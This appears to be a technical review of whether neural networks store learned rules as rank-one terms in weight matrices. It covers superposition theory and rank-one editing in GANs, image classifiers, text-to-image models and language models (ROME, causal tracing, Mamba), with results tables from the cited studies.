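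High capacity does not by itself refute the one-to-one claim, because a matrix can be split into more terms than it has dimensions. For example, the plain sum of 13,000 associations has one term per association, in a matrix whose rank is at most 1,000. Removing a term takes away the score that its key gave to the stored value, and typically changes the scores that other keys give to that value by about 3 per cent as much. A matrix trained by plain gradient descent from zero, with the usual loss for choosing among alternatives, is also a sum of one outer product per key, in which Λ is the right value, suitably scaled, minus a blend of competing values. But a sum with more terms than dimensions has even more alternative splits than the matrix M provides, and someone who saw only W would have no reason to prefer the split with one term per association.

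These results describe random keys and arbitrary pairings. Correlations between the entries of a key do not change the threshold if the keys are still normally distributed, because a change of coordinates removes the correlations. Real keys may cluster in ways that no such change removes, and a rule with many cases differs from a list of arbitrary facts. The threshold also describes the limit of large d. At the sizes Giorlandino and colleagues tested, trained memories stored more than the formula predicts, and the discrepancy shrinks only about as fast as 1/log p.

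The tolerance for interference also depends on keeping only the highest score at the end. Inside a deep network, errors can pass to the next layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) analyses a construction in which each circuit can use only a small fraction of the network's neurons, and the main source of error is signals leaking from active circuits into circuits that should be idle. The capacity of a single matrix is therefore a poor guide to how many multi-step rules a deep network can hold.

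### Several rules in one term

Two outer products merge into one whenever they share an input direction or an output vector. In the second case,

Λd₁ᵀ + Λd₂ᵀ = Λ(d₁ + d₂)ᵀ,

so two unrelated conditions that have the same effect on a layer can occupy a single term. A nonlinear step allows another kind of sharing. Take Λ = (1, −1) and follow the matrix with ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. A key whose dot product with d is 2 then produces (2, 0), while a key whose dot product is −2 produces (0, 2). The two outputs can go on to do unrelated things. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that some of their subcomponents had two roles of this kind.

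Alex Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) describes a construction with more extensive sharing. Gibson divides a layer into equal blocks of neurons. The input arrives with a label that identifies two blocks, i and j, and the network loads the input into block i. The label also applies a large negative bias to every block of the next layer except j, which keeps those blocks at zero. Only block j responds, through the weights from block i. The signal returns to block i in the following layer and continues to alternate between the two blocks. Every ordered pair of blocks has its own weights, so eight blocks give 64 circuits, exactly one of which runs at a time.

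Bushnaq and colleagues describe a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21, while Gibson's formula gives a width of 19 for eight blocks of one neuron each. Eight neurons in each layer perform the circuits' computations, and the others carry the labels. The weights between these sets of eight neurons in successive layers form an 8 × 8 matrix, and each of its 64 entries belongs to a different circuit. The eight circuits that start from the same neuron fill one column. A matrix with only one nonzero column is an outer product, so the weights of these eight circuits sum to a single rank-one matrix. The label selects which of the eight circuits runs by acting through the biases, so the matrix's input direction cannot determine this.

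Counting the terms in use does not separate these circuits either, because each input needs one term whether the split has eight terms or 64. Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows slightly faster than a term's frequency of use. For a term used n times, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). If each circuit runs ten times, the penalty is about 507 units for a term that combines eight circuits and about 277 in total for eight separate terms. The penalty favours the split most people would consider correct, but it is an additional assumption about what makes a component simple. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident it is the best choice and that they lack a principled measure of simplicity.

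Rank is even less informative with larger blocks. Gibson tested a similar construction with 16,384 circuits in 1,024 working neurons, divided into 128 blocks of eight. One circuit's weights between two blocks form an 8 × 8 matrix, which can have rank eight. The 128 circuits that leave the same block have a combined rank of at most eight, because they all read the same eight neurons. One circuit can therefore have the same rank as 128 together, even though every weight between working neurons belongs to exactly one circuit.

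Gibson built this network by hand, tested it only with one-layer circuits, and notes that the construction does not directly generalise to several circuits running at once. The network proves that one rank-one term can serve many rules, but it does not show how often training produces such terms.

Two participants in the online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* disagreed about what superposition implies for weights. One took it to mean that the same weights serve several computations. The other replied that in the existing theoretical constructions, the weights of the individual circuits add up to those of the whole network, and the circuits interfere because the weights of one respond to the activity of another. The ping pong network fits the second description. It has a correct division into circuits, but the division into rank-one terms does not have to match it.

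### Rules that need several terms

Suppose a layer represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle and has learned the rule "give the next day". The matrix for this rule rotates the circle by a seventh of a turn. This rotation has rank two, so it needs two rank-one terms; a single term would put all seven outputs on one line. The choice of terms is not unique, because any two perpendicular input directions split the rotation equally well. The one-to-one claim fails whether "the next day" counts as one rule or as seven associations, since the number of terms is two in either case.

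A single matrix cannot compute some conditions, such as whether two features are both present. Let a and b be features that are each either 0 or 1. Since a matrix is linear, its output for (1, 1) is the sum of its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so if it outputs zero for each feature alone, it also outputs zero for both together. Adding a nonlinear step solves this, because ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The rule "if a and b, output v" then needs a rank-one term to add the features, a bias to set the threshold, and a second rank-one term in the next matrix to write v.

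One could save the hypothesis by applying it only to the last step. Once a neuron detects "a and b", a rank-one term can map its activation to v. The same is true for any condition, however complicated, that earlier layers have reduced to one direction. This narrower hypothesis is easier to satisfy, but it leaves out how the network detects that the rule applies.

A network that computes many rules at once may use the same rank-one term in many of them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that must compute "a and b" for every pair of m features. If it can tolerate small errors, the number of neurons it needs grows only as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Eight times as many features make about 64 times as many pairs, but require only about four times as many neurons. In the network's first matrix, the weights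 from one feature to all the neurons form a single column, which is a rank-one term. With 1,000 features, each of these terms takes part in 999 rules, and each rule depends on two of them.

Hänni and colleagues' construction is sparse, but a small network trained on the same task in *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* learned a dense solution, in which every neuron helps compute every output. This is stronger evidence against neurons as the unit of storage than against rank-one directions.

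Attention requires pairs of terms for a different reason. An attention layer computes a query vector at one position in the text and a key vector at another, and their dot product is a score that affects how much information passes between the two positions. ("Key" has its attention meaning here.) The queries come from a matrix W_Q and the keys from a matrix W_K. If u_q d_qᵀ is a rank-one term of W_Q and u_k d_kᵀ is one of W_K, then, leaving aside an adjustment for distance, the two together contribute

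(d_q·x)(u_q·u_k)(d_k·y)

to the score between positions with inputs x and y. This is a product, so the query term contributes nothing unless there is a key term whose output vector overlaps with its own. A rule such as "at a verb, look back for its subject" needs both. One layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed had 15 query terms and 48 key terms in use, which gives 720 possible pairs. Two further matrices determine what information passes once the scores are set, so a complete rule of this type can involve four matrices.

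The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that recovering a mechanism that spans several ranks or layers requires grouping rank-one terms. This grouping needs its own criterion. Bushnaq and colleagues group terms used at the same position in the text, so their procedure can miss a query term and a key term that work together from different positions.

Depth also makes the location of a rule less definite. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) studies networks in which each layer squares some weighted sums of its input and adds the results to that input. In general, the behaviour of such a network determines its weights, apart from sign changes that don't affect the squares, but there are exceptions. In one two-layer example, the first input x₁ adds (α² + β²)x₁² to the second output, where α is a weight in the first layer and β a weight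 in the second. Only the sum α² + β² matters, so the effect can come from either layer or both. In another example, two rows of weights can sit in separate layers or together in either one without changing the output. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in whether a rule occupies one matrix or two.

Training may also produce complete duplicates. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) encouraged this in a toy model with two attention layers. During training, each layer's contribution was dropped with a probability of 40 per cent, but at least one was always kept, so each layer had to learn to work without the other. Minimising the number of terms in use favours keeping only one copy of each mechanism. The paper's decomposition missed many of the attention terms and left the duplicates in the unexplained remainder of the weights. Duplicates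 also complicate the most obvious test of storage, which is to remove a term and see whether the rule still works. If the network stored the rule twice, it may still work after one copy is removed, which wrongly suggests that the removed term did not store it.

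## Rewriting one visual rule in image models

The first tests of the hypothesis in a modern network used image generators, where anyone can see from the output whether a rule has changed. Bau and colleagues edited StyleGANv2 models of faces, churches and horses, which have about 30 million weights each, and a Progressive GAN model of kitchens, an older generator with 18.3 million weights. They wanted to match a few altered pictures while changing everything else as little as possible. Adjusting all the weights let the network memorise the altered pictures without acquiring a general rule. They therefore changed only one layer, measured success at that layer's output instead of in the finished picture, and let the weights move along only one direction or a few.

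### Treating a convolution as a memory

The edited layers are convolutions, which apply the same weights at every location of a grid. In a layer that receives 512 numbers per location and outputs 256, the weights form a block of 256 × 512 × 3 × 3 numbers. Convolutions are usually described as gathering information for each output location from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of inputs. Equivalently, each input location adds a 3 × 3 patch to the output, and overlapping patches sum. Bau and colleagues use the second description and regroup the block, without changing any numbers, into the matrix of 2,304 rows (256 × 9) and 512 columns described earlier. Each location's key then produces one patch as its value.

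The rank of a change depends on how the weights are arranged into a matrix. A rank-one change Λdᵀ to the 2,304 × 512 matrix responds to one pattern d at a location and adds one patch Λ around it. If the same weights are arranged by the gathering description, as a 256 × 4,608 matrix, the same change can have rank nine, one for each position in the patch.

Treating a layer as a memory works best where a patch of its features produces the same output whatever surrounds it. To find such layers, Bau and colleagues rendered small patches of a layer's features in isolation and compared the results with patches of the same size cropped from complete pictures. They measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. The patches matched well enough in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGANv2 and from layer 4 upwards in Progressive GAN. The edits reported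 below fall within those ranges, so they test the hypothesis only where neighbouring locations are fairly independent. In other layers, a rule might depend on several neighbouring keys at once, and a method that treats each location as a separate key could miss it.

### One direction from several examples

To make an edit, the user marks several places where the new rule should apply, such as four horses' heads. Each marked region supplies several keys, and the method has to reduce them all to one direction. Taking the direction in which the marked keys are largest would often select one in which all keys are large, not just the marked ones.

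Suppose that keys have two entries, with typical sizes of about 4 and 0.5, and that the two marked keys are (4, 1) and (−4, 1). Both have an unusually large second entry, while their first entries are ordinary in size and have opposite signs. Without rescaling, the dominant direction is (1, 0), and the keys' dot products with it are 4 and −4. Dividing each entry by its typical size turns the keys into (1, 2) and (−1, 2), whose dominant direction is (0, 1). Converting this direction back to the original units gives d = (0, 2), which has a dot product of 2 with both marked keys.

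In general, the method whitens the marked keys, K′ = C^(−1/2)K, finds the eigenvector q of K′K′ᵀ with the largest eigenvalue, and sets d = C^(−1/2)q. With only one marked key, this gives C⁻¹k∗, up to scale. Keeping the S leading eigenvectors gives S directions and allows a rank-S change. Bau and colleagues justify the choice by modelling ordinary keys as a Gaussian distribution and keeping the directions that carry the most information about the person's selection.

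### Fitting the new value

With d fixed, only Λ remains to be found. Writing f for the whole layer, including its biases, normalisation and other nonlinear steps, Bau and colleagues search for the Λ that minimises

‖v∗ − f(k∗; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖.

In the main version of the method, gradient descent changes the layer's whole matrix freely for ten steps. A projection then keeps only the part of the change that lies along d, and the process repeats for about 2,000 steps. One edit takes about eight seconds on a single graphics card.

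A pasted object usually covers several locations, each with its own key. If the change has rank one, it adds a multiple of the same patch Λ at every location before the nonlinear steps. Differences between the middle and the edge of a hat must then come from how strongly each location responds to d, from what the layer already draws there, or from later processing.

### The same layer with and without the constraint

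The most informative experiment compares this method with optimising the same layer without restricting the direction. Bau and colleagues made three edits and tested each on 10,000 generated pictures. They used a classifier to count smiling faces, and a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, to count the dome pixels that had turned into spires or trees. They measured unwanted changes with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, applied only outside the region meant to change. The table shows LPIPS values in brackets, and lower values are better. Before editing, 78.37 per cent of the faces were smiling.

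| What the edit could change | Smiling faces | Dome pixels to spires | Dome pixels to trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, along d, with projection | 84.37% (0.04) | 92.03% (0.02) | 48.65% (0.03) |
| One layer, along d, optimising Λ directly | 87.44% (0.14) | 80.03% (0.10) | 59.43% (0.13) |
| One layer, with d from a single image | 82.12% (0.05) | 90.14% (0.04) | 39.72% (0.03) |
| One layer, any direction | 90.94% (0.30) | 80.69% (0.29) | 41.32% (0.45) |
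| All weights | 85.78% (0.40) | 41.16% (0.36) | 10.16% (0.31) |

The rank-one tree edit changed more of the domes than the unrestricted edit did, with one fifteenth of the unwanted change. This is good evidence for the sufficiency claim, because a higher-rank change in the same layer did worse. The rank-one edit still left about half the dome pixels unconverted. Some of that may be because a treetop need not fill the outline of a dome, but too few pixels changed to show that the new rule reached every case.

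The smile edits show a trade-off between effect and realism. The unrestricted edit raised the share of smiling faces by 12.6 percentage points, and the restricted one by only 6.0. However, in 1,000 judgements between paired pictures, people found the unrestricted version more realistic only 6.8 per cent of the time. In another 1,000 judgements, they preferred the unedited face to the restricted edit 50.9 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The paper describes this edit as low-rank but does not give the rank.

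The comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. The unrestricted edit fitted a whole layer of weights to one pasted example, so it could easily overfit, and more examples might have helped. Bau and colleagues also did not test a rank-one change along another direction or repeat one edit at several ranks. Optimising Λ directly (second row of the table) searches the same rank-one subspace as the projection method, yet in the tree edit it produced about four times as much unwanted change. Some of the specificity must therefore come from how the optimisation reaches Λ rather than from the subspace.

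The watermark edit is a separate test of generalisation. Its target was a single picture from which switching off 30 neurons had removed the text. Bau and colleagues expected the rank-one edit to loosely imitate that rank-30 change, but it generalised better, removing text that switching off the neurons had left behind in other pictures. This is probably because ten annotated pictures determined d, which gave the edit more information about where watermarks occur than its one target contained.

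### Edits with more than one direction

The spire edit, which has the best figure in the table at 92.03 per cent, had rank ten according to the paper's appendix, so it is not a success for rank one. Removing the trees in front of buildings also used rank ten. Removing glasses from faces used rank three, and even then the side pieces of some glasses and the distortion caused by the lenses remained. The hat edit used rank one, as did lengthening horses' tails, removing earrings and removing the main windows of churches.

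Bau and colleagues do not report how rank-one versions of the higher-rank edits performed, so it is unclear whether those edits needed the extra directions. They may have needed them because the tip and sides of a spire require different patches, which a single Λ cannot supply. The rule "domes look like this" would then consist of several associations, each for a different part of the dome. This would weaken the claim that one visible rule corresponds to one rank-one subspace, unless every separately editable part counts as its own rule.

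The galleries of additional edits also make the edits seem to generalise better than they do. Each gallery shows the twelve pictures, out of 1,000 random ones, that respond most strongly to d, which are the ones the edit is most likely to affect.

Some edits may fail because of what other layers do. In his talk slides, Bau describes putting a door in the sky above a roof as a difficult case. Similarly, his thesis reports that switching on door neurons adds a door to a building but not to the sky or the grass. If later layers suppress doors in places where they make no sense, rewriting the association in one earlier layer may not be enough to produce a door there.

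### Reversing a rule about reflections

The edits described so far add, remove or reshape something in the picture, but the kitchen experiment reverses a relationship that the network had learned. Progressive GAN draws bright reflections on tabletops when the walls have windows, and removes the reflections when the windows disappear.

Bau and colleagues generated 15 kitchens, each with and without windows, by switching window neurons on and off. A person marked lit areas that were far from the windows and differed between the two versions. The researchers then optimised for a change that would make these areas dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. After the edit, adding windows reduced the reflections.

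The researchers found the direction d of the rank-one change by optimisation rather than from the formula C⁻¹k∗, using a singular value decomposition to reduce the change to rank one after every ten steps. They repeated this in each layer and kept the layer with the lowest loss, which was layer 6. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable direction exists in at least one layer, but it does not test the theory's prediction of which direction that should be. The paper illustrates the reversal with pictures but does not report how often it occurs in new kitchens.

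A rank-one edit can reverse the reflection rule even if the network did not store the rule as one rank-one term. Suppose that a tabletop's key is m + k with a window and m − k without one, so that the layer outputs W₀m + W₀k or W₀m − W₀k. If d·m = 0, d·k = 1 and Λ = −2W₀k, then adding Λdᵀ to W₀ exchanges the two outputs exactly. This works for any matrix W₀, including one in which the original response came from many terms, so the edit's success does not show how the rule was stored. The experiment does suggest that earlier layers had already encoded the presence of a window in much the same way across the 15 kitchens, so that one direction could reverse its effect in all of them.

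### Image classifiers

Classifiers offer a cleaner test, because researchers can count how many errors an edit corrects. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues adapted the method to networks that name the object in a photograph in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021). They start with a picture and an altered copy, such as a road and the same road covered in snow. The key is the layer's input at the snowy road, and the value is its output at the ordinary road. After the edit, the layer should treat snow on a road like asphalt. The procedure does not use the picture's class label.

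In their first test, Santurkar and colleagues edited VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, using one picture of a police van with snow texture pasted over the road. They then tested it on real photographs of seven other kinds of object in snow, including school buses and fire engines, with about 20 photographs of most kinds. The edit improved accuracy on several of these classes, while fine-tuning (further training) on the same example did not. On 246 ImageNet test pictures containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, or by three pictures.

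That small loss is good evidence that the edit is specific, but it leaves unclear what the new rule is. If the layer treated all snow as asphalt, the classifier should get worse at recognising classes such as "ski". Either the classifier recognises those classes without much help from snow, or the edit affects snow on roads more than snow elsewhere.

The second test concerned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions and can mistake a teapot for an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Santurkar and colleagues used one example to edit a single layer so that the model treated the written word as a blank label. This corrected all the errors in their photographs of six household objects. Fine-tuning only that layer corrected some of them. Fine-tuning that layer and all later ones corrected most, but the model then tended to classify other pictures as "teapot",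 the class used in training, and recognised real iPods less often.

For a larger evaluation, the researchers automatically altered many ImageNet and Places pictures, for example by giving every wheel a wooden texture. They edited the model with a few examples from one class, such as cars, and tested whether it also recognised other vehicles with wooden wheels. With three examples, editing often corrected more than 20 per cent of the errors in other classes. Fine-tuning helped with the class used for the examples but usually caused more errors than it corrected in other classes. Overall accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 0.25 percentage points with either method. For both methods, the researchers chose the layer and training settings using a validation set of altered pictures that included other classes, so the examples were not the only data used.

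Removing the rank-one restriction made the edits much less effective, both in the class that supplied the examples and in others. This result agrees with the one from the generators, and it comes from a direct count of errors over many combinations of object and texture. Santurkar and colleagues think that the restriction prevents the layer from overfitting the few examples. If so, the restriction helps partly because the edit has so little data, and an unrestricted edit with plenty of data might do as well. The finding also doesn't show how many rank-one terms the classifier originally used for wheels or snow.

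Edits to later layers worked better than edits to earlier ones, perhaps because later layers represent whole concepts more directly. In residual networks, each block adds its input back to its output through a "skip connection", which can weaken or cancel an edit made inside the block. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last layer of each block and counted the skip connection as part of that layer's output. When a rule bypasses a matrix in this way, changing the matrix cannot fully control the rule, even if a rank-one edit fits the matrix well.

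### Text-to-image models

Newer image generators work from written prompts. Most are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it gradually, using cross-attention layers to bring in information from the text. In each of these layers, one matrix turns the encoding of each word into an attention key and another turns it into an attention value. Each matrix can be seen as a memory that takes the word's encoding as its lookup key and returns the matrix's output for that word. These matrices are convenient to edit because their inputs depend only on the text, not on the unfinished picture.

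*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced TIME, a method that edits matrices so that a vague prompt produces the same outputs from them as a more specific one. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) builds on it with UCE, which takes less than a minute. Both solve a least-squares problem with an exact formula, much like the one for overwriting an association. However, a prompt supplies several encodings, and the change to each matrix can have a rank as high as the number of encodings it redirects. TIME also edits many layers. The widely studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers with two such matrices each, or 32 in total. A successful edit of this type is therefore weak evidence that a rule is stored in one rank-one subspace of one layer.

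*Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) is closer to the hypothesis. It edits cross-attention with the rank-one method that Meng and colleagues developed for language models. The aim is to personalise an image generator, which usually means teaching it to draw a particular object or person. Personalisation adds something the model did not know, so it cannot show how the model stored its existing associations.

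More recent evaluations are less favourable to the closed-form methods. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that these methods differ in how well they isolate a concept without harming unrelated features. In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested TIME and UCE on 24 edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4, such as making "a cat" produce a green cat. Using prompts that placed the subject in new scenes, they checked with CLIP whether each picture was closer to the new description than to the old one. They also used another model to check whether the subject was present and whether the whole picture matched the new description.

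TIME succeeded in 55.1 per cent of pictures on the first measure and 28.0 per cent on the second, and UCE in 46.9 and 21.5 per cent. The second measure is demanding, since even the unedited model achieved only 40.4 per cent when given the full description of the target. On the exact prompt that the edit changed, TIME reached 71.2 per cent, against 78.8 per cent for the unedited model with the full description. TIME therefore came closer to the unedited model's performance on the edited prompt than in new scenes.

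The two measures can also give different results. Gao and colleagues used CLIP to tune the settings of an extended version of TIME. This version raised the CLIP score by 26 percentage points, but the stricter score did not detectably change and the subject was missing more often. For example, a picture can become greener, and so closer to "a green cat", even if the cat is no longer there. In a follow-up with 23 other edits, a CLIP advantage of 21.4 points disappeared when the subject was required to be present. Evaluations that rely on a single automatic score may therefore overstate how well an edit generalises. The same caution applies to the domes-to-trees edit of 2020, where a segmentation network checked whether the new pixels were trees and no person assessed how realistic the result looked.

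Editing programs written by the language model GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the stricter measure, at 37.7 per cent. All 24 programs removed the update's response to a set of protected text encodings, whereas C⁻¹ limits that response only on average. Gao and colleagues could not establish that this feature caused the improvement, and they describe the comparison as exploratory. The updates were also not restricted to rank one. The program for the green cat combined up to four adjustable components across many matrices and limited one part of its calculation to rank 32.

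## Editing one fact in a language model

Edits to facts are easier to score than edits to pictures because researchers can check thousands of them against known answers. Meng and colleagues used such checks to test whether GPT models store facts as associations between keys and values in their feed-forward layers. They first traced where a model seems to recall a fact, then used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to rewrite facts there.

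### Tracing where the model recalls a fact

The main model, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. It keeps one vector, called a hidden state, for each token of the text. The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add to this vector. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so a token's hidden state cannot depend on the words after it.

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first, the researchers run the model normally and save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model loses most of its information about the subject. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved state and let the computation continue from there. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of that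 state.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single hidden state to its original value, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half the loss. States at the end of the prompt also had a large effect in the last layers, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them. The effect at the subject was a new discovery. By the last token of the subject, the model has already computed much of what it needs for the answer, before it processes what the sentence says about the subject.

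Restoring only the feed-forward contributions at the subject's last token recovered 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contributions recovered 1.6. In another experiment, the researchers restored an early hidden state but kept the later feed-forward contributions at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they matter because later feed-forward layers process them. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model add properties of the subject to its representation, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

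The figures of 6.6 and 1.6 come from restoring ten consecutive layers together. Restoring only one layer's contribution generally had a negligible effect, so the information seems to build up over several layers. This does not fit easily with the idea that a fact is one rank-one term in one matrix. The last token is also not always decisive. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the model depended on "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

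### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes the second matrix of the feed-forward part of layer 18. The key is the vector of 6,400 neuron activities that enters this matrix at the last token of "Space Needle". It varies somewhat with the preceding words, so ROME puts each of 20 short random texts, generated by the model, in front of the name and averages the resulting keys. Without these prefixes, the overall editing score in the table below would drop from 89.2 to 86.1.

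The value has to be a vector that makes the later layers output "Paris". ROME finds it by gradient descent without changing any weights. It replaces the layer's feed-forward output at the last token of the name with an adjustable vector, then updates that vector for up to 20 steps to make "Paris" more probable. This could also make the model describe the Space Needle as a different kind of thing, such as a museum, so a second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

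ROME then writes the new association into the matrix with the closed-form rank-one update derived earlier. It estimates the key covariance C from 100,000 keys collected from all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

As the theory predicts, the edit is almost certain to succeed on the original prompt. It can fail there only if no output at this point makes the later layers produce "Paris", or if the averaged key differs too much from the actual one.

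The key also identifies a subject rather than a whole fact. The words that show whether a sentence is about the tower's location, height or architect usually come after "Space Needle", so all these facts share nearly the same key at the last token of the name, and therefore nearly the same update direction d. The rank-one subspace belongs to the Space Needle as a subject, and its location is only part of what Λ changes. If "Space Needle to Seattle" and "Space Needle to its architect" count as two rules, they share a subspace, which contradicts the one-to-one claim. The claim could still hold if the rule is "Space Needle to everything the layer adds about it", but one rule would then contain many facts.

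### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 records from zsRE, a set of factual questions. They compared it with fine-tuning a single layer and with hypernetworks, which are separate networks trained to predict changes to a model's weights. ROME produced the requested answer in 99.8 per cent of cases and fine-tuning in 99.6 per cent. A hypernetwork called MEND did so in 75.9 per cent of cases as supplied and 99.4 per cent after training on zsRE data. ROME also handled paraphrases well, though not as well as the hypernetworks trained for this test.

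zsRE is poor at detecting damage, because it checks each edit against an unrelated fact chosen at random. Accuracy on these facts stayed within about one percentage point of the unedited model's 24.2 per cent with every method. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that a model initially considers unlikely. Each comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about similar subjects that should not change.

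The table shows the results for 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts for which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The third gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still more probable. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low figure lowers it sharply. KE is another hypernetwork, and Knowledge Neurons changes only the weights of a few neurons selected for their influence on the fact.

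| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

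ROME is the only method in the comparison that generalises to paraphrases without changing the answers for many similar subjects. Its overall score on the larger, six-billion-parameter GPT-J was 91.5. This is good evidence for the sufficiency claim, but little evidence that rank one itself is an advantage. KE and MEND also make rank-one changes and do much worse on similar subjects, so ROME's choice of direction and layer must account for much of its success. The comparison also doesn't include a higher-rank change that writes the same value into the same layer.

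The Knowledge Neurons method hardly changed the model's answers, which seems to count against neurons as the unit of storage. However, the method was designed for BERT, a different type of language model, and it may have failed because of how it selects neurons.

The scores compare only two possible answers, so a pass does not mean that the model would produce the new one. On the edited prompts, the new answer was on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one. On paraphrases, the margin fell to 62.7 points.

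The paraphrases also keep the subject's name unchanged. GPT models process text from left to right, so rewording the text after the name cannot change the key and tests only whether the new value works for differently worded questions. Changing the text before the name does alter the key, so it tests the direction d.

The third score tests facts about other subjects but not other facts about the same subject, which the edit is most likely to change because they share the same d. After an edit that credited the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL once generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift". They also asked 15 volunteers to compare passages generated after ROME edits with passages generated after limited fine-tuning. The volunteers more often chose ROME's passages as consistent with the new fact, but found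 them somewhat less fluent.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the traces also showed the strongest effects. Editing the attention weights of a late layer made the model repeat the new statement on the original prompt but not apply it to other prompts. The researchers took the agreement between tracing and editing as evidence that they had found where and how the model stores facts.

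Tracing and editing results agree when averaged over many facts. If edits work at a layer because the fact is stored there, they should work better for facts that tracing places in that layer than for facts it places elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit.

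ROME still edited these facts successfully. At layer 6, it achieved on average 99 per cent of the possible increase in the probability of the new answer, and it exceeded 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression over all the tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

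Hase and colleagues also found that tracing predicted little about edit success when they measured success on paraphrases and on similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL, switched to zsRE, or located facts by setting hidden states to zero. The weak prediction is therefore probably not just a result of nearly all the edits succeeding, which would leave hardly any variation to predict within a layer.

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong test, because the new fact need not be stored where the old one was. Erasing or strengthening the true fact should depend more on where it is stored, so Hase and colleagues tried both. To match tracing as closely as possible, they also edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Across all tasks and editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation in editing success explained by the choice of layer.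 The relationship was clearest in the task with the noisy name, where tracing added about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing measures which hidden states carry information about the fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. A strong edit in one layer can apparently override what several others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to.

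This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. They made it before these results, partly because an earlier experiment had found that swapping adjacent layers of BERT made little difference. Hase and colleagues point out that swapping layers arbitrarily can badly damage a model, which makes interchangeability surprising. The two findings are compatible if only neighbouring layers are similar enough to be swapped.

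The dormant pathways described by Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of why edits succeed in layers that do not seem to hold the fact. Feed-forward layers have room for many such pathways. In GPT-2 XL, the second matrix of each feed-forward layer maps a key of 6,400 numbers to an output of 1,600, so at least 4,800 dimensions of the key have no effect on the output until an edit connects them to the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that dormant pathways probably exist in every feed-forward layer between two parts of the model that exchange the relevant information.

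### The same edit in Mamba

Mamba is a different kind of language model, with neither attention nor separate feed-forward layers. Each of its blocks carries information along the text in a continuously updated state and uses a gate to control how much of the result to let through. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts in a version with 2.8 billion parameters. Instead of adding noise, they replaced the subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé. The strongest effects again appeared at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in later ones.

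Sen Sharma and colleagues then applied ROME to three matrices in each block, using 2,000 facts from CounterFact. One matrix feeds the updated state, another feeds the gate, and the third produces the block's output. Edits to any of them could score high overall in a range of early to middle layers, but edits to the gate matrix suddenly became much less effective at some middle layers. The output matrix worked best, although the traces could have suggested editing the gate matrix because its effects are more concentrated at the subject.

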